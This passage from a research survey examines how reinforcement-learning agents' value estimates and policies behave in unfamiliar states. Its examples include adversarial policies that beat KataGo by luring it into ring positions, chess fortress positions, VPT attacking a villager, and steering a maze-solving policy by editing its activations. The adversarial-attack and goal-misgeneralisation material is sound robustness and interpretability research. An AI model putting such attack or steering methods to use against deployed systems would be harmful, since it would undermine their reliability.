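where $\mu$ gives the actions to penalise and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value, though the proof doesn't cover deep networks in general. Without the second term, which raises the recorded actions, the estimates fall too far. The table shows this, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists excessive underestimation as a weakness of the simpler penalty.

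These results are about unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Kumar and colleagues point out that offline training never uses the value of a state outside the dataset, though the finished policy may well reach one. PPO is also less prone to overestimation, because its targets contain no maximum and the agent keeps playing while it learns. If it overvalues a state, it tends to go there, and training can correct the estimate. After training ends, errors in the values of new states go uncorrected, but overestimates are not systematically selected unless another part of the system searches for high values.

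Some planning agents generate states to aim for and then choose among them. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of these agents accept the states they generate as targets even when those states are impossible to reach. Zhao trained a separate evaluator to estimate whether a target is feasible and reject it if not, which substantially improved several kinds of planning agent.

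### Why the results are compatible

The findings on extrapolation can look contradictory, since they have outputs growing without limit, settling at an average or coming out too high. But they apply under different conditions:

| What is unfamiliar | Conditions | What the output tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs much larger than in training | ReLU network without layer normalisation | Follow a straight line, possibly without limit |
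| Inputs much larger than in training | At least one normalised layer | Level off |
| Pictures or text with different content | Many input numbers of ordinary size | Drift towards the average training target |
| Actions missing from the record | Targets that favour the highest estimate, with no new play | Come out too high |

Ziomek and colleagues explain why both the straight line and the drift can occur. When an input consists of very many numbers, the similarity $\Theta$ is almost constant until the input becomes very large. An unfamiliar picture of ordinary brightness can therefore get a nearly constant output, even from a network whose output would grow without limit as the picture got brighter. Training inputs with this many numbers are also often almost perpendicular to one another, which makes unlimited growth less likely.

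This last point may not hold for games, because pixel brightness is never negative and so raw frames from the same game usually point in broadly similar directions. The upper limit on brightness is the main protection for a value head that learns from pictures. A CoinRun frame with a strange object in it is no larger than a normal frame, so the drift towards the average, with its exceptions, is the more relevant result.

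### A villager in place of a tree trunk

In VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters, an old feature seems to respond to a new situation. VPT learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, and was then trained by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. It starts almost every episode by walking to the nearest tree and chopping four logs.

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, replaced the trunk of a tree with a villager in brown clothes. In ordinary villages, VPT had sometimes attacked villagers who stood under leaves but stopped when they ran away, so the team held this one in place with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. In one run, it then opened its empty inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree.

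The team thinks VPT mistook the villager for a trunk. Heat maps suggested that, from a distance, VPT relied more on a tree's leaves than on its trunk, and one of the image-processing layers showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. In a more direct test, the team recorded activations in front of a tree and in an empty field, then added three times the difference to the network as it played. VPT kept punching the air. When they subtracted the same amount, it didn't punch a tree right in front of it. Something in those activations evidently controls attacking, although the change also left VPT unable to do things it could do before.

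None of this shows that the villager itself activated a trunk feature, because the scene also contained real leaves with logs above them. In one recorded episode, VPT punched the villager for about three seconds before looking up to chop the logs, so it may have been heading for a real tree with the villager in the way. Putting an object that looks nothing like a trunk under the same leaves would help distinguish the two explanations.

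In a preliminary test, Jucys and colleagues blocked any attack to which VPT gave a probability below 99%. VPT left the villager alone and still chopped a real tree, so it may have been less certain about attacking the villager. But it then got stuck trying to dig through grass, an ordinary step in its task.

VPT valued the villager only in the behavioural sense that it treated the villager as something to chop. The experiments recorded VPT's actions, which might not have matched the output of its value head. They also used a single trained network, and Jucys and colleagues expect that retraining from other random starting weights could produce agents that treat the villager differently.

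## Value heads of strong Go and chess programs in unfamiliar positions

CoinRun and Crafter are simple games, and a more skilful agent with wider experience might have more reliable values. The strongest Go and chess programs are a good test of this. These programs play far better than any human, and they learned from huge numbers of games against themselves. They also use their value heads during play, so a wrong value can make them lose.

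### How search uses the value head

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play Go, chess and shogi, is the model for most of these programs. Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each move and a value $v$, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, give its training loss as

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p$$

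Here $z$ is the result of a game the program played against itself, $p$ is the policy's list of move probabilities, and $\pi$ is the list the program's search produced. The value head learns to predict $z$, and the policy learns to match $\pi$.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations through many simulations, also called visits. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest

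$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $P$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N$ counts earlier visits and $C$ controls exploration. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result goes into the average $Q$ of every move on the way there. At the end, the program plays the move with the most visits.

$Q$ is therefore mostly an average of the value head's outputs. If 1,000 evaluations have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging reduces it to about 0.003. But if they all share an error of 0.1, the average is also off by 0.1.

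### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's policy head to predict replies.

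The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. Without search, KataGo won only 3 of 250 games. Yet after its last move, its value head always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning, and its network predicted an average lead of 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86 points. The adversary's network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right, so a network can learn to value such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network was wrong because its games against itself looked very different.

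They then barred KataGo from passing early, which stopped this attack completely, and trained a new adversary. This one found another weakness. It sets up a small group that appears lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary gradually encircles the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. The attack also worked with the passing rule removed:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
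|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits and loses to human amateurs.

In the games it lost, KataGo's estimate of its own chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Not all of these high estimates were wrong, because a value depends on who is playing, and KataGo's value head learned from games between copies of itself. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo was far ahead until move 189, and could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. After move 189 nothing could save the ring, so any later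 estimate of a near-certain win was wrong, whoever was playing.

A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, and beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without computer help. The expert could in effect predict that KataGo would overvalue its rings of stones in positions it had never met, but only after an automated search had exposed the error.

### What search can and cannot repair

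More search did help KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary trained against deeper search set deeper traps, with the capture coming on average about 8 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6 in the games with less search. In five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move even when given a billion.

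Suppose the value head gives 0.98 to every position in a losing line of play until the capture, which it scores at −1. If only one simulation in 1,000 reaches the capture, the average value is still 0.978. The average falls once some simulations have reached the capture, because the search also favors the opponent's best moves and so sends later simulations there more often. Search can therefore correct a wrong value if it reaches positions that the head values correctly, but searching more positions doesn't help if all those within reach have the same error.

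The search in AlphaZero and KataGo at least follows the real rules of the game. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, searches with a model of the game that it has learned for itself. This model predicts rewards, values and move probabilities, but not what the next screen or board will look like. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, asked how well it evaluates policies other than the one that gathered its training data. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three games: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. Their measure of error compares the actual rewards $r$ over $h$ steps with the model's predictions $\hat r$ when the actions come from a policy $\pi$:

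$$\left|\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\,\big(r_{t+k}-\hat r_{t+k}\big)\right]\right|$$

MuZero's model became less accurate as the policy diverged from the one that had collected the data. This limits how much MuZero can improve its play by planning. The policy's move probabilities ease the problem by directing the search towards actions the model predicts more accurately, but they also make the search less likely to try an unusual action that would have worked better.

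These errors are in predicted rewards, not in the value head's output, and none of the three is a board game. The result is still a warning about search in general, since a program may evaluate unfamiliar plans badly.

### Training KataGo against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with rings. Within months, the original adversary almost never won. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the improved KataGo and against two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the result. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly, whereas a convolutional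 layer combines only neighbouring ones.

| Defence | Visits per move | Won by a new adversary | Adversary's training compute, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo after one year of ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo after 1.4 years of ring positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
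| The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer had little training and the adversary's total includes that of the original adversary it started from.

Defending against a known attack was easy. When Wu added positions from the adversary in the first row, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits dropped from 65% to 3%. But another round of training produced the adversary in the third row, which still captured rings, like most of the successful attacks, but rings of a different shape and size. Such differences hardly matter to a human, because the defence is always to capture the stones inside the ring first.

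The networks evidently learned to handle the kinds of ring they had met but did not learn a feature that covered rings in general. A shortage of examples can't be the whole reason, because 18% of the defender's training games in the arms race were against an adversary. But those games came from only nine adversaries, each developed from the one before. This fits Hilton and colleagues' hypothesis that general features depend on the variety of training, although Tseng and colleagues did not test it directly. The arms race also weakened the defender's ordinary play. The original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

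One new attack, which didn't involve a ring, led KataGo to give up two stones in a place where a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the version with a year of extra training when that version searched at 512 visits, but it worked less well against deeper search. Tseng and colleagues also mention ResTNet, another team's program that combines convolutional layers with a transformer. It did better than a convolutional network on a set of ring positions but was still vulnerable.

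### Looking for the cause inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions in which only one contained a complete ring. In a pair based on a real game, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring. This changed the score by at most a point and didn't affect the safety of any group or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is a cleaner counterfactual test than most of those in Crafter, because the change barely affects the true value.

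They also compared activations and found that two or three channels in the 26th layer changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. These channels did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was broken in both positions. Extra training on ring positions also altered them. However, the team did not test whether changing these activations would change the evaluation, and the versions with and without the extra training began to differ several layers earlier. The channels may therefore reflect the problem rather than cause it.

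Wu has proposed an explanation. A convolutional network has to pass information about a group from point to point along its stones. In a ring, that information could travel back to where it started, so the network might count the same empty points several times and greatly overestimate the group's safety. This fits the symptoms but remains a hypothesis.

The vision transformer's losses suggest that convolution isn't the cause, or at least not the only one. Even the original adversary, which had never played the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the likelier cause is self-play, or training a program against itself. If both copies overvalue a ring, neither has a reason to attack it, and the games contain no evidence of the mistake. CoinRun had the same problem, since no training level separated the coin from the end wall.

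### Chess positions built to confuse computers

Some legal chess positions almost never arise in normal play. In the best known, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But the pawns lock in Black's queen and rooks, and the bishops all stand on dark squares, so they can never attack a king that stays on light ones. White can draw by moving the king back and forth.

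Zahavy and colleagues collected a set of such positions, along with fortresses, in which the weaker side holds a draw behind a barrier that the stronger side can't break. A version of AlphaZero with a reduced training setup solved 3.64% of the set with a million simulations per position. In the original Penrose position, its policy gave every legal move the same probability, and its value estimate pointed to a win before search and a loss afterward. In a related position, search corrected a predicted win to a draw.

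The network could learn these positions. When AlphaZero could start training games from them, without seeing the solutions, it solved 96.23%. When the positions were split at random into training and test sets, it solved 88.24% of the test set. But when it trained on one Penrose position and was tested on another, the solve rate was only 11.76%. As with KataGo's rings, training helped much more with similar cases than with different ones.

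The main remedy Zahavy and colleagues tried was to train a diverse team of players within one network, which received the player's number as an extra input. Every player except one earned a bonus for placing its pieces differently from its most similar teammate. When a puzzle counted as solved if any player solved it, the team solved more puzzles than the player without a bonus, and it solved two notoriously hard Penrose positions.

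In practice, the program has to choose a player without knowing the answer. The team's usual rule was to take the players whose search values were close to the highest and choose the one with the lowest value, to guard against overestimates. With ten players and 100 million simulations, the team solved 9.16% more puzzles than the player without a bonus on a set of 200 hard positions. On the Penrose set, the difference was −0.61%, within the margin of error. Diversity supplies more candidate solutions, but choosing among them still relies on values, which are unreliable in these positions.

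### Would a formula based on chess concepts still work?

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* fitted a formula of human chess concepts to the program's value head. During training, material gained weight in the formula before king safety, threats and mobility. Control of space gained a little weight late in training, and a measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces had a small negative weight.

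The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik provided some independent support for this order. Before seeing the weights, he studied 100 games between each pair of successive versions. He judged that the version after 16,000 training steps evaluated material only crudely, and that the version after 32,000 steps evaluated material well but underestimated attacks on its king.

However, the formula was fitted to positions from human games, and it gives each concept the same weight everywhere. In the Penrose position, White is behind by a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn, worth 29 pawns by the usual piece values. A formula based on piece counts would predict an almost certain loss. The correct result is a draw, and the raw value that Zahavy and colleagues reported pointed to a win. The formula would therefore have mispredicted both the correct result and the value head's output, though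 the two teams studied separately trained networks. Adding mobility would help account for the trapped pieces, but its weight would still come from ordinary games.

Even in ordinary games, predictions that fit well overall can have errors that follow a pattern. The same work used AlphaZero's activations to predict the score that another chess program, Stockfish, gave each position. The predictions explained more than 75% of the variation in the scores. The positions with the largest errors included 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Many were probably halfway through an exchange of queens, when counting the pieces on the board is least informative.

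KataGo's rings are harder for this approach to handle. A person listing what matters in a Go position would have no reason to include whether a group forms a ring, since breaking the ring can leave the true value almost unchanged. But KataGo's network responds to rings, so the list would have to include them to forecast its valuation.

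## Goal representations in a maze-solving policy

To learn what a trained PPO agent is heading for, researchers have to look inside its policy. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a policy that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. They found activations that track the cheese's location, and they could often send the mouse somewhere else by changing just one of them.

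To test novel states, the team put the cheese where it had never been in training and recorded where the mouse went. In other experiments, they left the picture alone and changed the network's activations partway through the computation. Such an edit can show what an activation does, but it may also put the network in a condition that no picture would produce. All the results concern the policy, not the output of the value head.

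### The network and its training

The network is one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues trained, which differ in where the cheese could appear. Network $n$ was trained with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right $n \times n$ squares of the maze. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network with $n = 5$, which trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct path connects any two squares.

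This network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, making it much larger than the one Hilton and colleagues designed for CoinRun. It also keeps the shortcuts between layers, which they removed from theirs. The network takes the whole maze as input at every step and has no memory.

Unlike the CoinRun agent, this mouse could not ignore its target in training, because a mouse that went to the corner area and stopped would often have missed the cheese. Going to the corner was enough only with $n = 1$, and the mouse trained that way never went out of its way for cheese. When the team moved the cheese out of the corner area, the mouse trained with $n = 5$ sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes went towards the corner, and in a few mazes did neither.

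Much of the work in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) first appeared in a post of the same title. A comment on the post treats the mouse's mixed behaviour as evidence against the view that training selects goals that maximise the training reward, because the mouse often goes to the corner even though this does not maximise that reward. But the rule "go to the cheese if it is near the corner, and otherwise go to the corner" would have earned full reward in training, where the cheese was always near the corner. The mixed behaviour therefore shows that the training rewards did not determine what the mouse would do when the cheese was far from the corner, rather than that the mouse learned to earn less reward in training than it could have.

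### Predicting which way the mouse turns

If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, you can't tell from the mouse's path whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner. In other mazes, the two routes split at a square that Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training area. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of those mazes.

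The team then tried to predict the outcome from three distances:

- $d_1$, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- $d_2$, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- $d_3$, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{reaches cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \beta_3 d_3)}}$$

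The coefficients $\beta$ were fitted on 80% of the mazes and tested on the other 20%, for each of ten random splits. The three distance coefficients were negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when it is far from the corner or the decision square.

| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "reaches cheese") | 71.4% |
| $d_1$ only | 77.3% |
| $d_2$ and $d_3$ | 75.9% |
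| $d_1$ and $d_3$ | 81.9% |
| $d_1$ and $d_2$ | 81.7% |
| All three | 82.4% |

With all three distances, the formula makes a little over a third fewer mistakes than the constant guess. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Turner and colleagues describe one maze in which the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner.

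The effect of $d_2$ might arise only because the agent samples its moves, so a longer path gives it more chances to stray even if its tendency to head for the cheese is unchanged. To check this, Mini and colleagues edited a maze by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping both straight-line distances the same. The policy became far less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square itself, so the longer path does affect the choice.

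The evidence for $d_3$ is weaker. Discounting depends only on the number of steps, so an agent that maximised discounted reward would not be affected by how close the cheese looks on the screen. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby does help to activate this mouse's pursuit. But $d_2$ and $d_3$ are correlated at 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate, and dropping either one loses less than a percentage point. In a second set of 10,000 runs, Turner and colleagues found that $d_3$ did not help in some of their regressions. The paper also repeats the analysis on the networks from $n = 3$ to $n = 15$. The coefficients of $d_1$ and $d_2$ were negative in all 13, but that of $d_3$ was zero or positive in four.

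The formula predicts behaviour in novel states from a few familiar features. But the team needed about 4,200 runs in such states to fit it, so it doesn't show that someone could have worked out the numbers from the training alone. The direction of the effects was easier to foresee, because in training the mouse earned its rewards by turning towards cheese that was close to it and to the corner. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether straight-line distance would matter after accounting for the number of steps.

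### Channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. Grietzer looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, with no other visible effect. The team identified ten more channels by eye that follow the cheese.

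Such a match doesn't show how the rest of the network uses these channels. To find out, Mini and colleagues used activation patching:

1. Run the network on a second maze and record the activations of the 11 channels.
2. Run it on the first maze, but replace the same 11 channels with the recorded ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the action probabilities with the original ones.

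If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from a maze that has different walls but the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior. Using activations from a maze with the cheese somewhere else should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other location.

Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the 11% figure would be close to zero, so they must carry a little other information too. The 40% figure is harder to judge, because moving the cheese often doesn't change which way the mouse should turn.

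The team also averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the location of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. Unexpectedly, replacing those channels changed behaviour more than replacing the others, even when the cheese was in the same place. The team suspects it had picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour. Averaging over all squares also hides big changes at a few important ones.

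The patching worked best when the cheese in the second maze was near the training area, and the mouse then went to that location. When the cheese in the second maze was in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. It often ignores real cheese that far away too, so the copied activations had much the same effect as real cheese.

### Steering the mouse with one activation

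Mini and colleagues then set an activation by hand instead of copying one. They fixed one position in channel 55 at +5.5 at every step and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even when this meant ignoring real cheese.

To measure how well this works, they calculated a normalised path probability for each target square. Let $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_t$ be the direct path from the start to the target and $a_i$ the move that follows it at square $s_i$. Then

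$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right moves, so a long path doesn't score lower than a short one just because it has more steps. For these tests, the team removed the cheese from the maze.

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average over all target squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised it to 0.695. These averages measure how likely the mouse is to take each step along the path to the target, not how often it gets there. If every step on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk it without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. It reaches the target more often than that because it can turn back after a wrong move.

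Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese outside the 11 channels. Hilton and colleagues had found a similar limit in CoinRun, where removing the buzzsaw feature did much less harm than making the buzzsaws invisible.

The farther a target lies from the path between the start and the top-right corner, the less likely the edits are to send the mouse there, though editing several channels raised the probability at every distance. Below the post, a member of the team roughly estimated that, with edits of about 11 activations, the mouse would reach a target in the top left about 50% of the time and one in the bottom right about 14% of the time.

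Editing different channels among the 11 can have different effects. Editing channel 88 had almost the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected only certain parts of the maze. Not every agent has channels that specialise in one kind of object, since *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports finding none in its agent that collects keys and opens locks.

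### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also edited the whole layer at once with steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that one adds to activations to change what the network does. Let $A(m, c, p)$ be the layer's activations when the maze is $m$, the cheese is at $c$ and the mouse is at $p$. Write $p_0$ for the starting square and $\varnothing$ for a maze without cheese. The cheese vector is

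$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, p_0) - A(m, \varnothing, p_0)$$

and the edit adds it with some strength $\alpha$, wherever the mouse is:

$$A'(m, c, p) = A(m, c, p) + \alpha\, v_{\text{cheese}}$$

With $\alpha = -1$ and the mouse still at the start, the result is exactly $A(m, \varnothing, p_0)$, as if the maze had no cheese. At any other square the terms no longer cancel, so the algebra doesn't determine what effect, if any, the edit has there.

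Turner, in *Maze-solving agents*, added a second vector. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze has a path all the way to the extreme corner. Turner therefore changed the maze to make a higher top-right square reachable, called here $m'$, and took the difference:

$$v_{\text{corner}} = A(m', c, p_0) - A(m, c, p_0)$$

(The main text of the paper prints this subtraction the other way round, but its appendix gives the order shown here.)

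Mini and colleagues tested both vectors at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Each worked in one direction only:

| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No effect on turning towards the cheese | Much less likely to turn towards the cheese |
| Top-right | More likely to turn towards the corner | No less likely to turn towards the corner |

Random numbers of similar size made the policy incoherent, so the cheese vector doesn't work just by disturbing the network. Grietzer suggested that subtracting it stops the network from detecting cheese at one place. Adding it would then do nothing, because the network already detects the cheese there. In a toy example, later layers respond to a cheese signal $d$ with strength $\min(d, 1)$, and visible cheese gives $d = 1$. Subtracting 1 from $d$ removes the response, but adding 1 leaves it unchanged.

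Grietzer's explanation implies that a cheese vector from one maze should work in another if the cheese is in the same place, and it did. The team's trials suggest that the cheese has to be within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes, subtracting the vector also had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, but in a few others the behaviour differed, so the explanation is incomplete. It may not hold for every network either. In the network with $n = 6$, adding the cheese vector did make the mouse seek the cheese more, at least in the one maze Turner reports.

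The top-right vector is more puzzling, and Turner doesn't explain its asymmetry. It may contain only the extra attraction of a path to the extreme corner. The original maze has no such path, so there would be nothing to subtract. The mouse's ordinary tendency to go up and right would come from something else, which the vector doesn't affect. This explanation would fit the results, but nobody has tested it.

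The top-right vector also transfers between mazes, though less reliably from a small maze to a large one. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector makes the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner. Turner was surprised that any of this worked, because the network had never trained with such additions and its layers are highly nonlinear.

Subtracting the cheese vector also worked in the other networks whose mice go out of their way for cheese, though the result for $n = 2$ was ambiguous. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular training run. However, all these networks have the same design and play the same game, and each maze contains only one cheese.

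### From a location to a direction

The 11 channels track the cheese's location. Another researcher later looked for where the network converts that location into a move, and where the misgeneralisation arises.

The researcher made two mazes that differed by a single piece of wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 summed to a large number when the path to the cheese went up and a small number otherwise. Other channels in that layer seemed to represent other directions, such as channel 73 for right.

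These channels behaved differently once the cheese was outside the training area. With the cheese in the usual corner, a total above 30 in channel 121 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the cases with such a total, but this usually led to the corner and not to the cheese. Channel 73 gave similar results at decision squares:

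| When channel 73 is strongly active | Cheese in the training area | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse goes right | 98% | 98% |
| The cheese is to the right | 98% | 33% |

The last layers use the channel in the same way in both kinds of maze, but the relation between the channel and the cheese changes. The misgeneralisation must therefore arise earlier in the network, where something activates "go right" on the way to the corner as well as on the way to the cheese.

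These are observations in novel states. The researcher also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% without the edit. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. It isn't strong evidence about where the mistake originates, because almost any edit that weakened upward moves would help a mouse whose cheese is at the bottom.

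### Does channel 55 represent a belief or a desire?

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter on their post objected that it could just as well represent a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change an agent's beliefs about where the cheese is, but not its desire for cheese. On this view, the edit to channel 55 misleads the mouse about the cheese's location without changing its goal.

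The team gave two replies. The first was that "motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the agent to a place, normally the location of the cheese, so changing where the mouse is drawn changes its motivation. Any motivation in a network must consist of simple operations that don't look like wanting individually. The second reply was that the 11 channels seem to start different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. A plain record of the cheese's location would not need so many versions.

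The commenter agreed that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it is hard to know which false belief would lead it to put all the red balls in a blue basket, for example. The commenter thought it would be more useful to find the part that determines what the agent does with its beliefs. The team did not claim that their method would reliably control such agents, and said they were more interested in how learned motivations are structured.

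The experiments support the objection for the 11 channels. A desire for cheese should apply wherever the cheese is, but the cheese vector only works near the place it came from. Subtracting it often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it doesn't make the mouse seek the cheese more strongly. One commenter on *Maze-solving agents* interpreted the top-right vector in a similar way. If the mouse values being high up, being far to the right and finding the cheese, the vector could act as a false belief that a path leads all the way to the corner. The mouse would then go there without any change in what it values.

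*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) adds evidence that the network can detect the cheese without acting on it. The study put the same mouse in a maze with no inner walls, which is itself a novel state. Cheese changed the policy's preferred moves when the mouse was nearby and had almost no effect when it was far away. Yet linear probes on the activations of most layers classified cheese as present or absent with perfect accuracy, wherever the mouse was. In later layers, the cheese's effect on the activations depended more on its distance from the mouse, most of all in the fully connected layer just before the two heads.

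This suggests that the network registers the cheese early and only later determines how much it matters. If so, a channel that represents the cheese's location is only an input to whatever makes the mouse go there. But the study compared activations without editing them, so it doesn't show which differences affect the mouse's moves. Decisive evidence would be an edit that made the mouse seek cheese more or less keenly wherever the cheese was, while a probe could still read the cheese's correct location from the edited activations.

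The answer also affects how much we can learn about new objects from the edits. If channel 55 stands for "cheese is here", an unfamiliar object that activates it should attract the mouse wherever cheese would. Testing this would require pictures with new objects, but Mini and colleagues only moved the cheese and the walls.

### What people predicted in advance

Before publishing any results, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked readers to predict them. The questionnaire in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* gave the facts about the training and asked for probabilities. The project was inspired by shard theory, which holds that trained agents are best described as collections of influences that become active in particular contexts, not as pursuing one fixed objective.

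Readers gave probabilities from 0.5% to 80% that the network plans towards a single objective. The team concluded that it has several goals that depend on context. The regression supports this description of its behaviour, but a single objective that combined several distances could also produce context-dependent choices.

Another question was whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing a small share of activations. One reader gave a 75% probability that this would not be possible at all, while another gave 7%. The edit that worked changed one of the layer's 32,768 activations, or 0.003%, which is less than the smallest share in the questionnaire, 0.01%. But the team did not report whether it met the 75% condition. Another reader gave 75% to a more specific prediction, that no edit to less than 10% of the activations would bring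 the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. By the team's rough estimates, the mouse reached the top left 50% of the time and the bottom right 14% of the time, so the prediction was wrong only about the top left.

Turner also made predictions, including an 80% chance that the cheese vector would work in at least 7 of the 14 other networks, which turned out to be too cautious. The first idea for a top-right vector worked, although Turner had given it a 30% chance.

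The questionnaire also asked whether the value head and the policy would agree. For each square $s$, let $s_a$ be the square that action $a$ leads to. The two heads agree at $s$ if

$$\arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s) = \arg\max_a V(s_a)$$

which means that the policy's most probable move leads to the neighbouring state with the highest value. Two readers gave these probabilities that the heads would agree at least 75% of the time:

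| Where | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision squares, cheese anywhere | 85% | 20% |
| All squares, cheese anywhere | 80% | 40% |
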